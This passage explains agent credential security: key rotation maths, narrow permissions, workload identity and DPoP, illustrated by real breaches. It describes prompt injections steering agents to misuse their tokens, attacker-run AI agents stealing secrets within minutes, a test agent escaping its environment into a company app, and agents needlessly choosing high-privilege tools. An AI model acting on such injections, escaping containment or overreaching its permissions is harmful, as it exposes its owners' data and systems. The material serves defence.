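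In a larger case, the owner may never have rotated the keys. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that Microsoft disabled 73 of its repositories in June 2026, after an attacker allegedly planted credential-stealing malware in them. The security firm Cloudsmith and the malware-analysis site OpenSourceMalware traced the break-in to GitHub secrets that had been stolen and used in mid-May, and that Microsoft had apparently left in place. Microsoft confirmed that it had removed repositories while investigating "potential malicious content" and had notified a small number of customers. Its quoted statement does not mention the secrets, so the claim that the attacker reused them comes only from the outside researchers.

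Revoking the right key can still leave an attacker with access, because many systems issue temporary tokens to programs that have already identified themselves. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, on the Python Package Index. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the toolkit. It copied credential files and read the environment variables of up to 300 other processes. It also tried to request new identity tokens from cloud services on behalf of the machine it ran on.

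StepSecurity, one of three companies that analysed the packages, said nobody had confirmed whether these requests succeeded. It also warned that rotating stored secrets does not cancel identity tokens that a service has already issued. Eric Paulsen, of the software company Coder, argued that a build system able to request tokens "is itself a credential". Malicious code that remains on such a machine can keep requesting tokens after the owner has replaced every stored key. StepSecurity therefore advised affected users to rebuild their machines from a clean copy and review what the machines' identities allowed them to do.

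### Access created in the meantime

An attacker can use a few minutes of access to create a second way in. In Microsoft's cloud, a program signs in through a service principal, an identity that can have more than one secret. Someone with permission to edit this identity can add a secret of their own, which keeps working after the owner replaces the original. Microsoft (2026) describes an intruder, Storm-2949, that tried this so it wouldn't have to depend on the user accounts it had compromised. The attempt failed because the intruder lacked the necessary permissions.

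Storm-0940, a group Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state, had more success using ARTEX, an open-source tool in which AI agents plan and carry out attacks. According to the Italian site Cybersecurity360, the group's agents added credentials to existing applications until one assigned itself the Global Administrator role. In several cases they gained privileged access within three hours of first contact. Replacing the key that let them in would not have removed the credentials they had added.

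The last step is therefore to search the service's records for new keys, accounts and role assignments. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, which presents GitGuardian's findings and advice, recommends this search after every rotation that follows a leak. It adds that the search is difficult because a valid key produces a valid sign-in, so the thief's requests look like normal application traffic.

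The search also has to go back to when the vulnerability was introduced. Cline audited every release since 21 December, when it added the vulnerable job, rather than only those since it learned of the flaw. It compared the published npm packages with the source code file by file and found no unauthorized versions from before the February attack.

If an attacker abuses the secret of a supplier's application, customers can block the application, but only the supplier can replace the secret. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how Storm-0940 compromised ConnectWise, which makes software for managing IT systems, and abused application credentials across Microsoft 365 environments. The group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organizations' accounts, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting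 tool to attacker staple in three months*.

### How long a stolen key stays useful

A simple model shows how much scheduled rotation can achieve when every step works. Suppose the owner replaces the key at intervals of T, and the old key stops working immediately. The key leaks at a uniformly random moment in the cycle, and the attacker then needs time D to find it and start using it.

The time left between the leak and the next rotation is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. The attacker succeeds if that time is longer than D. For D below T:

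Probability that the key still works = (T − D) / T = 1 − D/T

If the key does still work, the attacker has between zero and T − D left to use it, or (T − D)/2 on average. Multiplying this by the probability of success gives the mean usable time per leak, with leaks that come too late counted as zero:

Mean usable time = (1 − D/T) × (T − D)/2 = (T − D)² / 2T

The table applies these formulas to a fast attacker, who needs five minutes, and a slow one, who needs 12 hours.

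| Rotation every | Key still works, D = 5 minutes | Mean usable time, D = 5 minutes | Key still works, D = 12 hours | Mean usable time, D = 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 99.99% | 15 days | 98.3% | 14.5 days |
| 24 hours | 99.7% | 11.9 hours | 50% | 3 hours |
| 1 hour | 91.7% | 25 minutes | 0% | 0 |
| 15 minutes | 66.7% | 3.3 minutes | 0% | 0 |

Moving from monthly to daily rotation hardly changes the chance that a key stolen by the fast attacker works, but it cuts the mean usable time by a factor of about 30. That would remove most of the access of someone reading a company's email over several weeks, but it may not stop someone who needs only a few minutes to copy a single customer database. Even with rotation every 15 minutes, two-thirds of stolen keys work, for an average of five more minutes each. Rotation prevents a large share of break-ins only if T is close to D or shorter.

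Overlap between the old and new keys gives attackers more time. If the owner issues a new key every hour but leaves each old one active for another day, every key works for 25 hours. If a leak is equally likely at any point in those 25 hours, the fast attacker's mean usable time rises from 25 minutes to 12.4 hours.

Usable time also depends on when a key leaks. People probably handle a key most on the day they receive it, when they paste it into files and test it. A key that leaks right after it is issued gives the attacker almost the whole rotation cycle to use it, so with monthly or daily rotation the fast attacker's mean usable time could be nearly twice the figure in the table.

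Detecting a leak helps regardless of the rotation schedule. If the owner revokes the key an hour after the leak, the fast attacker has at most 55 minutes to use it, whether the next planned rotation is a week or a year away.

Rotation gives no such protection when a prompt injection makes the agent misuse its own key. The agent already has the key, so D is zero and the probability of success is 100% for every T. The formula gives a mean usable time of T/2, which is too low because the agent also receives the next key. If a prompt injection in a bug report makes the developer's agent try to delete a branch, the agent can do it with a key she issued one second earlier.

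A leak route that stays open is nearly as bad. Suppose a harness prints its environment variables to a log each time it restarts with a new key, and an attacker who can read the log needs five minutes to start using each key. With hourly rotation, the attacker has access for all but the first five minutes of every hour. Here 1 − D/T, or 55/60, is the share of the time that the attacker has a working key. Rotating more often reduces that share, but the owner can end the access only by closing the route.

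### Five minutes from search to theft

The fast attacker's five minutes come from a real case. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November, describes attackers who searched GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications and used them to act inside the affected organizations. In one case, according to Help Net Security, an AI agent found a secret and signed in as a service principal. Five minutes after starting its search, it began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's secrets manager. A secrets manager may hold many other keys, so one leaked secret can force an owner to rotate everything stored there.

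The agent's first batch of requests to Key Vault failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one. Help Net Security writes that no human helped the agent. The Argentine news site Infobae more cautiously describes Microsoft's evidence as sequences compatible with adaptive problem-solving.

Those five minutes are counted from the start of the agent's search, not from the leak, and the secret could already have been public for an hour or for years. For a key in a public repository, D also includes the wait until an attacker looks there. Infobae notes that the figure describes one observed case and is not an average. Five minutes is a reasonable assumption for an attacker who is searching when the key appears, but many leaks will take longer to find.

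The failed rotations suggest that real attackers can be much slower. Someone used Cline's token eight days after the company removed the vulnerable job. Trivy's attacker published the malicious releases 18 days after the first rotation, and about a month passed between the two attacks on Microsoft's repositories. These are intervals between visible events, and an attacker could have quietly used the access sooner. Still, a complete rotation every week would probably have stopped the Cline attack, and might have stopped the other two if the attackers could not read the new secrets.

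Accounts differ on whether the agent in the five-minute case used ARTEX. Microsoft's summary of its report says ARTEX was used for the GitHub searches, but attributes what followed to "agents operating on behalf of threat actors". Help Net Security treats the case as part of a campaign built on ARTEX, and *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) also says the tool was used for the searches. Cybersecurity360 writes that Microsoft attributes the case to agentic software in general, then says the agent was not ARTEX, which does not follow. Based on Microsoft's summary, the agent probably used ARTEX, but the summary does not confirm it.

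Which tool an attacker uses makes little difference to the owner of a leaked key. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that have used ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing, including attacks on credentials. ARTEX's author made the project closed-source in October, but by then it had more than 12,000 forks (copies of the repository under other accounts). Help Net Security also lists several similar tools.

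### Keys that nobody replaces

The model depends on someone eventually rotating the key, which often doesn't happen. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. At least three years had passed, so even annual rotation would have invalidated all of them.

The figure comes from a vendor and leaves out secrets that owners had revoked before the first test. Some of the keys that still worked may also protect nothing valuable. The result therefore can't show how quickly a typical company responds to a leak, but it is good evidence that many leaked keys have no working rotation schedule.

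Some owners who notice a leak only delete the key from the code, which leaves it in the repository's history. To test how easily an agent could find such keys, GitGuardian gave a version of ARTEX without a secrets scanner a simulated repository containing nine credentials, some of them in old versions or on side branches. In every run where the agent investigated, it began searching within 13 seconds and found eight of the nine, including a cloud key that the next commit had removed. The model refused to use the keys, so the test measured only its ability to find them.

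A repository's owner can rewrite its history but has no control over forks. Chen and colleagues reported the keys they found in agent skills and then checked whether developers had removed them. Keys deleted from 107 original repositories were still present in more than 50 forks. The researchers call these keys active in one passage but describe no test of whether the services still accepted them, and a copy of a revoked key is harmless. The figure of 107 is also doubtful, because the researchers say elsewhere that developers fixed 91.6% of the hard-coded cases, which would be 98 of the 107 affected skills.

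### The case for rotation

Scheduled rotation can end an attacker's access even when nobody has detected the theft. If an attacker copies the developer's key from a log and leaves no visible trace, monthly rotation still cuts the attacker off within 30 days. This works only if the attacker has not set up another way in and cannot read the new key.

After a known leak, the owner has to replace the key regardless of the rotation schedule. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and GitGuardian both advise treating any secret in a public repository as compromised and revoking or rotating it without waiting for proof of abuse. WorkOS, a developer platform company, rotated the credentials for connected services after a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped its test environment and broke into an internal sales application. It did so even though the researcher had deleted the stolen data and shared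 it with nobody.

GitGuardian also advises owners to find out which applications depend on a key before rotating it, so that the change doesn't cause an outage. That takes time, which an owner may not have, as GitGuardian's account of the five-minute theft shows. An owner who already keeps a list of dependent applications can check it and rotate the key quickly. An owner without a list must either rotate immediately and risk an outage of unknown size, or investigate first and give the thief more time. If the key can read a company's other secrets, rotating immediately is usually the better choice.

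Automation makes frequent rotation practical if agents can reload a key without losing their work. When keys rotate hourly or more often, tokens that expire on their own may be simpler, because the owner doesn't have to remember to revoke old keys.

When an agent moves to such tokens, or to a broker, the owner still has to revoke its old API key. Cline now publishes to npm through a system in which GitHub's build jobs prove their identity, and it has revoked its long-lived tokens. If it had switched without revoking the exposed token, whoever held that token could have kept publishing software under Cline's name.

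## What narrower permissions do and what they leave exposed

If the developer's key has no permission to delete branches, the code host will refuse a request to delete one, whether it comes from the agent or from a thief with a copy of the key. Rotating the key or moving it out of the agent doesn't change what the key is permitted to do. Of these measures, only narrowing the key's permissions directly limits the damage an authorized call can do.

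Kenney and colleagues scored this difference for their own credential vault. On a scale that runs to 25, they rated the risk from a key pasted into a prompt at 25 without the vault and 4 with it. The vault reduced the risk from a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements about their employer's product, although the small reduction for excess permissions is at least not favourable to it.

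### Ways to narrow a credential

A key's owner can restrict the actions it permits, so that an agent using it can read bugs but not close them. The owner can also restrict the key to certain resources, such as one repository, folder or database table. Companies that keep many customers' data in one system can restrict a token to a single customer, or tenant. If an agent uses such a token to answer a customer's email, a prompt injection in the email can't make it fetch another customer's orders.

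Kenney and colleagues also recommend separate identities for reading and writing. The developer's agent could read bug reports with one identity, while a small program posts comments with another. An instruction planted in a bug report would then reach only the agent that reads. But if the program posts whatever the agent sends it, the agent can still write through it.

### One GitHub token, narrowed in steps

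Suppose the developer uses GitHub and now wants the agent to comment on bugs as well as list them. GitHub's older personal access tokens can cover every repository she has access to. She can limit the newer ones to chosen repositories and to particular kinds of data, such as code or issues.

| What the token covers | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|
| All her repositories, with full read and write access | Copy all the private code, change or delete branches, and read and edit issues everywhere |
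| One repository, with the same access | Do the same things in that repository only |
| Issues in that repository, read and write | Read private bug reports, and post, edit or close issues in her name |
| Issues in that repository, read only | Read private bug reports |

Restricting the token to one repository protects the developer's other projects, and restricting it to issues protects the code. She can't restrict it further to comments only, because GitHub's permission for writing comments also covers closing issues and changing their labels. A read-only token would be enough for the agent's original job of listing bugs.

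Even the last token is a secret that the agent can copy into a log or a script, and a thief can use it from anywhere. The thief could read private bug reports, which may describe unfixed security flaws or contain keys that users pasted in by mistake. With the token that can write, the thief could also post a prompt injection as a comment in the developer's name. If another agent reads the issue, trusts comments from the team and has access to the code, the thief may be able to change the code with a token that only covers issues.

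### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Usually only the service can issue a narrower token, but the Macaroon and Biscuit token formats let the holder add restrictions without contacting the service. This is useful when one agent gives part of a job to another.

A macaroon does this with HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code and that nobody can practically run backwards. The service starts with a secret key K and an identifier for the token, and each new restriction uses the previous code as its key:

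s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "repository = app")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "action = read issues")

The first agent receives the identifier and s₀ from the service and calculates s₁ and s₂. It gives the second agent the identifier, both restrictions and s₂. When the second agent makes a request, the service recalculates the chain from K, compares the result with s₂ and checks that the request meets both restrictions. The second agent can add another restriction, but to remove the second one it would need s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂. Biscuits use public-key signatures instead, so a service can check a token without holding the key used to issue it.

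*Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) describes a proposal by Cao and colleagues to extend OAuth in a similar way, letting an application restrict its own token with a small policy program. In all these schemes, the agent that narrows a token still has the broader one, and an attacker who controls that agent can use it. The narrowing therefore has to happen before the token reaches any agent that reads untrusted text.

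### A sharing link that covered 38 terabytes

In 2023 the security company Wiz found a link on GitHub that Microsoft's AI researchers had published to share open-source image-recognition models. The link contained a SAS token, which gives anyone who has it access to files in Microsoft's cloud storage. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft AI Researchers Expose 38TB of Data*, the token covered the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. The files included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages.

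The token also allowed full control instead of read-only access, so a stranger could have deleted or overwritten files. Wiz pointed out that the published models were in a format that can carry executable code, so an attacker could have altered the models to infect anyone who downloaded them. Microsoft invalidated the token within two days of Wiz's report and said the leak had exposed no customer data.

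Microsoft had meant to publish this token. If the token had given read access to only the model files, a thief would have gained nothing that the public didn't already have, so secrecy and rotation would have mattered very little.

### Storm-3168 and the roles it inherited

A Microsoft investigation from September 2026 shows how quickly an intruder can use broad permissions. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that an attacker Microsoft calls Storm-3168 took over two service principals in one organization's cloud. Both belonged to ordinary applications, not AI agents. With the first, the attacker completed more than 300 discovery operations over about 15.5 hours. With the second, it attempted more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations in 35 minutes.

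During the worst of the destruction, which took about seven minutes, the attacker tried to delete storage accounts more than 100 times and succeeded in deleting most of the accounts it targeted. It also deleted a Key Vault and two other resources. Microsoft concluded from the timing and the overlapping use of tokens that the attack was automated.

The second identity's roles, which included Contributor and Storage Account Contributor, allowed this, so the attacker didn't need to defeat any access control. Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure* likewise attributes the scale of the damage to the permissions the attacker inherited. Neither account explains what the application needed those roles for. If it only read and wrote files, it didn't need to delete whole storage accounts, and a narrower role would have prevented most of the loss.

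Clubic adds that an employee had earlier posted credentials for one of the identities in a public GitHub issue. Someone edited the post, but the secret stayed in the edit history. Microsoft couldn't confirm that the attacker got in this way.

Storm-3168 also retrieved access keys for storage accounts. Microsoft (2023) had warned that such keys give full access to an account's settings and data. Some built-in roles let users list the keys even if they only need to read data, so someone with a role that looks limited can obtain a much broader credential. Revoking the application's secret doesn't affect these keys, so the owner has to replace them separately.

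Some deletions failed because of protections separate from the identity's permissions. Biometric Update reports that resource locks, which block changes to a particular resource, and deletion protection on storage stopped some of the operations. Attempts to delete SQL databases failed only by luck, because the attacker used an unsupported version of the interface.

A lock is useful when an application needs a broad role, if the application can't remove the lock. Microsoft has since begun testing a similar protection for identities. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra adds a seven-day safeguard against irreversible identity deletion* (2026) explains that it blocks permanent removal for seven days after deletion, and that administrators can't switch it off once they have enabled it. An attacker can still delete an identity and disrupt whatever depends on it, but the owner has a week to restore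 it.

Narrow permissions also prevented Storm-2949 from adding its own secret to a service principal. But Microsoft reports that the group continued the intrusion by compromising three more user accounts.

### Scopes that are coarser than the task

An owner can only choose from the permissions the service offers. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) gives the example of an agent that has to transfer $100 to Bob. OAuth scopes usually cover a kind of action, so the agent gets permission to make transfers, and an attacker can use prompt injection to make it send a different sum to someone else with the same permission.

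*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that derives the permitted operations from the user's request, including details such as the amount and the recipient. The paper reports that the system admitted every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call in its tests. This result is encouraging, but the researchers assembled the benchmark themselves, and it is weak evidence of how the system would handle requests such as "pay whatever this invoice says", where the details come from a document that an attacker may have written.

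It is sometimes unclear which permission is the narrowest. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft publishes for Graph, the interface to its cloud services, and that Google publishes for 517 of its interfaces. A grant is a set of permissions. It is sufficient for a task if it allows every operation the task needs, and it is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only some of those operations and no others.

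Xu found two or more different minimal grants for 29.8% to 33.3% of Graph tasks, depending on the type of access, and for 3.2% of Google tasks built around a single resource. For example, either of two permissions is enough to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something, and the other allows 565, 61 of which change something. The first is better if the owner mainly fears snooping, and the second is probably better if she fears damage.

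Other choices are easier, but the provider's labels don't show the difference between the options. An application that manages OAuth permission grants in Graph can use a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where an interface accepts requests) or one that reaches 11, and Microsoft assigns both the same privilege level. Xu generated the tasks from the tables instead of observing real agents, so the percentages describe the permission systems, not how often agents encounter the problem.

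Xu also asked six models to choose among permission grants that were each sufficient for the task. In 1,708 decisions, they picked a minimal grant 99% of the time but the one allowing the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time. In a separate test that offered only minimal grants, the models chose the narrowest 54.6% of the time, which rose to 79.9% when they were told how many operations each grant allowed. The models had been choosing largely by name, which is often all the information a person has when approving a permission request.

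### Permissions for the widest task

The developer's agent may list bugs on Monday, fix one on Tuesday and publish a release on Friday. If she gives it one set of permissions for the week, they must include permission to publish, so a prompt injection in Monday's bug reports can make the agent publish a release. Requests for overly broad permissions were common before agents, too. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* cites Dimova and colleagues' finding that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web asked for unnecessary scopes.

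Agents do not reliably choose low-privilege tools, even when those tools are sufficient. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks, each with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools that could all do the job. Six of the models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

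Tool failures made this worse. The researchers simulated temporary faults, such as connection errors, in the low-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in only 5 cases, but it switched to one in 13 cases after trying a single low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. An agent with broad permissions may therefore use them most when something has gone wrong.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a way to set an agent's permissions for each task. A small language model reads the task description before the agent starts and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks from an invented company and tested it on 100 others, giving dangerous permissions more weight in the results.

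Limiting each agent to its department's role removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, compared with an agent with all 15 permissions. Adding the predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%, but 23% of the tasks then lacked a permission they needed, and the reduction includes those wrongly removed permissions. Before the tests, Noyan had set a 10% limit for such failures and a standard for precision, and no configuration met both.

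Claude Haiku 4.5 granted too few permissions on 11% of tasks and unnecessary ones on 42%, compared with 21% and 23% for the small model at the same setting. An attacker who can influence the task description can also get extra permissions granted, so the prediction has to be based on the user's own request.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the permissions an agent needs instead of predicting them. The agent submits a plan, and the system works out the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers the planned calls. It asks the user to approve any new scopes and blocks every call outside the approved ones. In tests on synthetic requests to ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, this added 1% to 6% to the running time. When language models tried to choose the least permissions themselves, proprietary models reached 70–83% optimality and open-source models reached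 20–34%. The paper also identifies six real connectors with more permissions than they needed.

MiniScope relies on users to make sensible decisions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. People may stop reading requests that arrive so often. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but the approval rate is little evidence that users catch the bad ones. MiniScope also doesn't stop misuse within an approved scope, so an agent with permission to send email for the user can still send email for an attacker.

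*Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies, including narrower credentials and restricted network access, and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model. An owner would therefore need to test her own agent with the permissions she plans to give it.

### Narrow permissions that combine

Suppose an agent has one token that can only read a customer database and another that can only post comments in a public repository. Each token's permissions look modest on their own, but a prompt injection can make the agent read customer records with the first and publish them with the second.

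Giving an agent both a database token and a token for posting comments matters more for misuse than for theft. A thief who copies the database token can download the records without the other token. An attacker who can only plant instructions needs the agent to send the data out, which it can do with the comment token. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a test of this kind, in which a calendar invitation contains instructions to email the user's salary information to an outside address. The agent has to read the invitation to do its job, so the system should allow it to do so but block the email.

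Security writers call the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta", and Microsoft's Rule of Two forbids a combination much like it. Noyan tested rules that forbid similar pairs of permissions, such as reading the database and making web requests. When the rules applied to everything a department's role allowed, without the task-by-task predictions, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted exposure in three departments. They also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics.

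Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission from the forbidden pair, but the department's role included both, so the rule removed one before the task began. A rule that blocked one permission only after the agent had used the other would have let those 56 tasks through, but Noyan did not test this version.

*AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's calls as it runs. Its rules prevent the agent from holding a dangerous pair of permissions at once, and it tracks which data came from untrusted sources. It can therefore treat an email address that the user typed differently from one that arrived in a stranger's message. Someone must decide in advance which pairs are dangerous, which data to distrust and which details of a call are sensitive. The researchers wrote these policies separately for each domain, using descriptions of the tools and tasks. An owner who gives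 her agent a new tool would have to revise them.

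## Short-lived and key-bound tokens

An agent that uses short-lived tokens must keep getting new ones. If it gets them by presenting a stored password, an attacker who steals the password can get tokens too. The OAuth application secret in the five-minute theft was a password of this kind. Tokens obtained with such a secret soon expire, but anyone who has the secret can get more until its owner replaces it.

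Workload identity removes the stored password. The platform that runs a program signs a statement about what the program is and where it runs, and a token service accepts this statement instead. Key binding makes a copied token useless without the matching private key. An owner can use either or both, but a hijacked agent can still misuse its access while it runs.

### Getting a token without a stored password

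Suppose the developer's company moves her bug-listing agent to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which the Kubernetes software starts and supervises programs. The bug reports are in a database at an outside cloud provider. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho (2026), in *Workload Identity Practices*, describe how a program in this position gets access:

1. Attestation: the platform checks what it is running, such as which account the agent uses and which machine it is on.
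2. Identity: the platform gives the agent a signed credential that names it.
3. Exchange: the agent sends this credential to the cloud provider's token service, which checks the signature and its own access rules, then returns an access token for the database.
4. Use: the agent sends the access token with each database request.
5. Expiry: the access token stops working, and the agent repeats the exchange if it still has work to do.

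The credential in the second step is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed text. In SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, the JWT contains a name such as `spiffe://example.org/bug-agent`, an expiry time and an audience, which is the service that should accept the token. The token service needs only the platform's public keys to check the signature, so the company and the cloud provider never share a secret. An administrator must first tell the token service which platform to trust and what each named program may do.

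OAuth's standard request for the exchange is called token exchange (RFC 8693). The agent submits its current token, names the service it wants to reach and requests a scope, which the server can narrow. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) lists the ways to get short-lived tokens from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and GitHub. Not all of them remove the stored secret. GitHub, for example, issues installation tokens to a program that signs its request with an app's private key, and that key has no expiry date.

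Each token should have only one audience. If a token names two services, either can present it to the other and act as the agent. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho also advise using a separate credential for the exchange. If the agent sent the cloud provider a token that its own Kubernetes cluster accepts, the provider could use that token to act as the agent inside the cluster.

### Where the first proof comes from

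SPIFFE lets an agent get its identity credential without a password that an attacker could steal. The agent connects to a local interface, the Workload API, which doesn't require callers to authenticate. The software behind the interface then looks up facts about the calling process, such as its attributes in the operating system's kernel and its Kubernetes labels. The agent doesn't supply these facts itself, so it has no secret to store for this step.

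The first proof therefore comes from the platform, so anyone who controls the platform can start a program under any identity. The token service also has to check the right details. Build systems can give each job an identity that includes the repository branch it came from. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho warn that a service that doesn't check the branch may give code from an untrusted branch the same access as code from a protected one. Cline now publishes its software with this kind of identity, so its security depends partly on which jobs npm accepts.

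Attestation shows which program is running, but a prompt injection changes only the text the model reads, so a hijacked agent passes the same checks and gets the same tokens. *Secrets, Out* (2025), in which the security vendor Palo Alto Networks argues for giving every agent a SPIFFE identity, says this would make agents prove their identity on every request. Those checks would help a company trace an action to a particular agent, but an agent following an attacker's instructions would still pass them.

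### The metadata endpoint

Programs on a cloud machine can request a token from the metadata endpoint, a fixed internal address that is often 169.254.169.254. If the owner has assigned the machine an identity, an ordinary web request to this address returns a token for that identity. In many clouds, this is a bearer token.

If the endpoint identifies callers only by network address, it can give this token to any code in the agent runtime, because every process on the machine shares that address. That code may include the harness, the shell commands the model writes, several MCP servers and all the packages they depend on. A prompt injection only has to get the model to write one command that queries the endpoint. The token then enters the context as tool output and can spread like the key the developer pasted into her chat. The malicious agent-framework packages of November 2026 tried to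 get cloud tokens without involving a model.

Endpoints can also check the caller's user account or process, which stops other programs on the machine from getting the token. This keeps the token from the agent's commands only if they run under a different account or process from the harness. Some endpoints require a special header to protect against server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a program to fetch an address the attacker chose. An agent's tool for reading web pages may be open to this attack, and the header requirement stops it if the tool can't set headers. It doesn't stop an agent with a shell, which can add any header to its requests.

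The developer can instead run the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network route to the endpoint and let only the harness fetch tokens. If the agent doesn't need a cloud identity, she can remove the identity from the machine.

Kubernetes often delivers tokens as files, which the agent may be able to read with its ordinary file tool. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho prefer files and local interfaces to environment variables because monitoring and debugging software often copies the variables elsewhere, and they forbid environment variables for these credentials where the platform offers an alternative. They also tell developers to assume that flaws in a program can expose its credentials even when the platform isolates the program correctly, and an agent that follows instructions in a bug report has such a flaw.

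### How short is short-lived?

Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho advise that a token should not outlast the program instance it represents. In their draft's examples, the SPIFFE token expires five minutes after it is issued, while the Kubernetes token expires after 365 days. Someone who copied the Kubernetes token from a log could use it for months, unless the service that received it checked whether the cluster had cancelled it. Owners who move to workload identity therefore have to check when their tokens expire, because the platform may not issue short-lived ones by default.

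A token can also outlast its task by a few minutes, which adds up when many agents run short tasks. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, considers 100 agents that complete two-minute tasks with 15-minute tokens, in 1,000 cycles a day. Each token stays valid for 13 minutes after its task ends:

100 agents × 1,000 tasks × 13 minutes = 1,300,000 minutes, or about 21,667 agent-hours a day

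Artis rounds this down to 21,666. The multiplication is correct, but an agent can't do 1,000 two-minute tasks one after another in a day, because they would take 2,000 minutes and a day has 1,440. It can do at most 720, which gives 15,600 agent-hours. To reach the published figure, each agent would have to run some tasks at the same time.

At any given moment, 650 tokens (15,600 agent-hours divided by 24 hours) still work although their tasks have ended, compared with 100 in use. The table applies the same method to other arrangements, always with 100 agents working continuously.

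| Arrangement | Leftover agent-hours a day | Leftover tokens at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| New 15-minute token for each task | 15,600 | 650 |
| New 5-minute token for each task | 3,600 | 150 |
| One 15-minute token for every seven tasks | 171 | 7 |
| New token for each task, cancelled when the task ends | 0 | 0 |

Artis proposes a design in which tokens last five minutes by default. He says the design reduces leftover validity to nearly zero, but that is true only if tokens stop working when the task ends. If they stay valid for the full five minutes, 3,600 agent-hours of leftover validity remain.

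The third row shows why leftover validity is a poor measure of risk. Reusing each token for seven tasks removes almost 99% of it, but each token then needs enough scope for all seven tasks, and a thief can still find a working token at any moment. The calculation also doesn't estimate how many tokens leak. If the platform deletes an agent's memory and files when a task ends, most leftover tokens may be out of attackers' reach.

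A shorter lifetime does help when a token leaks while the agent is using it. A 15-minute token that leaks during a two-minute task works for at least another 13 minutes, long enough for the attacker in the rotation model who needs five. A five-minute token would expire by the time that attacker was ready to use it. But an attacker whose program uses each token as soon as it arrives would succeed with either.

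### How DPoP binds a token to a key

Another approach is to make the copied token useless straight away. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define an internet standard for this. It uses a key pair, in which the private key makes signatures and the public key checks them. For the developer's agent, it would work like this:

1. Her agent generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
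2. When it requests an access token, it sends a small signed message, called a DPoP proof, that contains the public key. The authorization server binds the access token to that public key, for example by recording a hash (a short fingerprint) of the key in the token.
3. For every request to the database, the agent signs a new proof and sends it along with the token.
4. The database's server checks the token and the proof, and refuses the request if either is wrong.

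The standard lists 12 checks for the server to make on a proof. Several concern the format, and the table shows what the others are for.

| What the proof contains | What the server checks | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The public key and a signature | The signature is valid, and the token is bound to this key | Using a token without its private key |
| A hash of the access token | It matches the token in the request | Using the proof with a different token |
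| The request's method and web address | They match the actual request | Using a proof for reading one record to delete it, or sending the proof to another service |
| The time of signing | It is recent enough | Using an old proof |
| A nonce (an unpredictable value from the server), if the server uses one | It matches the value the server sent | Preparing proofs long in advance |

Each proof also contains a unique identifier. A server can remember the identifiers it has seen and reject a proof that arrives twice.

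If a log captures one of the agent's requests with all its headers, a thief who reads the log can use a bearer token from it to call the database from anywhere until the token expires. With DPoP, the thief gets the token and one used proof, which works only for the same method and address, and only for a short time. Signing another proof requires the private key, which the agent never sends.

DPoP also protects against a malicious service. An agent may connect to dozens of MCP servers, and it has to send each one a token. A malicious server could try to reuse a bearer token at another service that accepts it, but it can't reuse a key-bound token because it can't sign a proof for the other service's address.

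A DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body or the part of the address after the question mark. Systems along the way may rewrite parts of a request, so a signature over everything would often fail. If the server didn't track proof identifiers, a thief who got a token and a fresh proof for posting a comment could post a different comment. The standard requires HTTPS because DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to prevent this kind of tampering.

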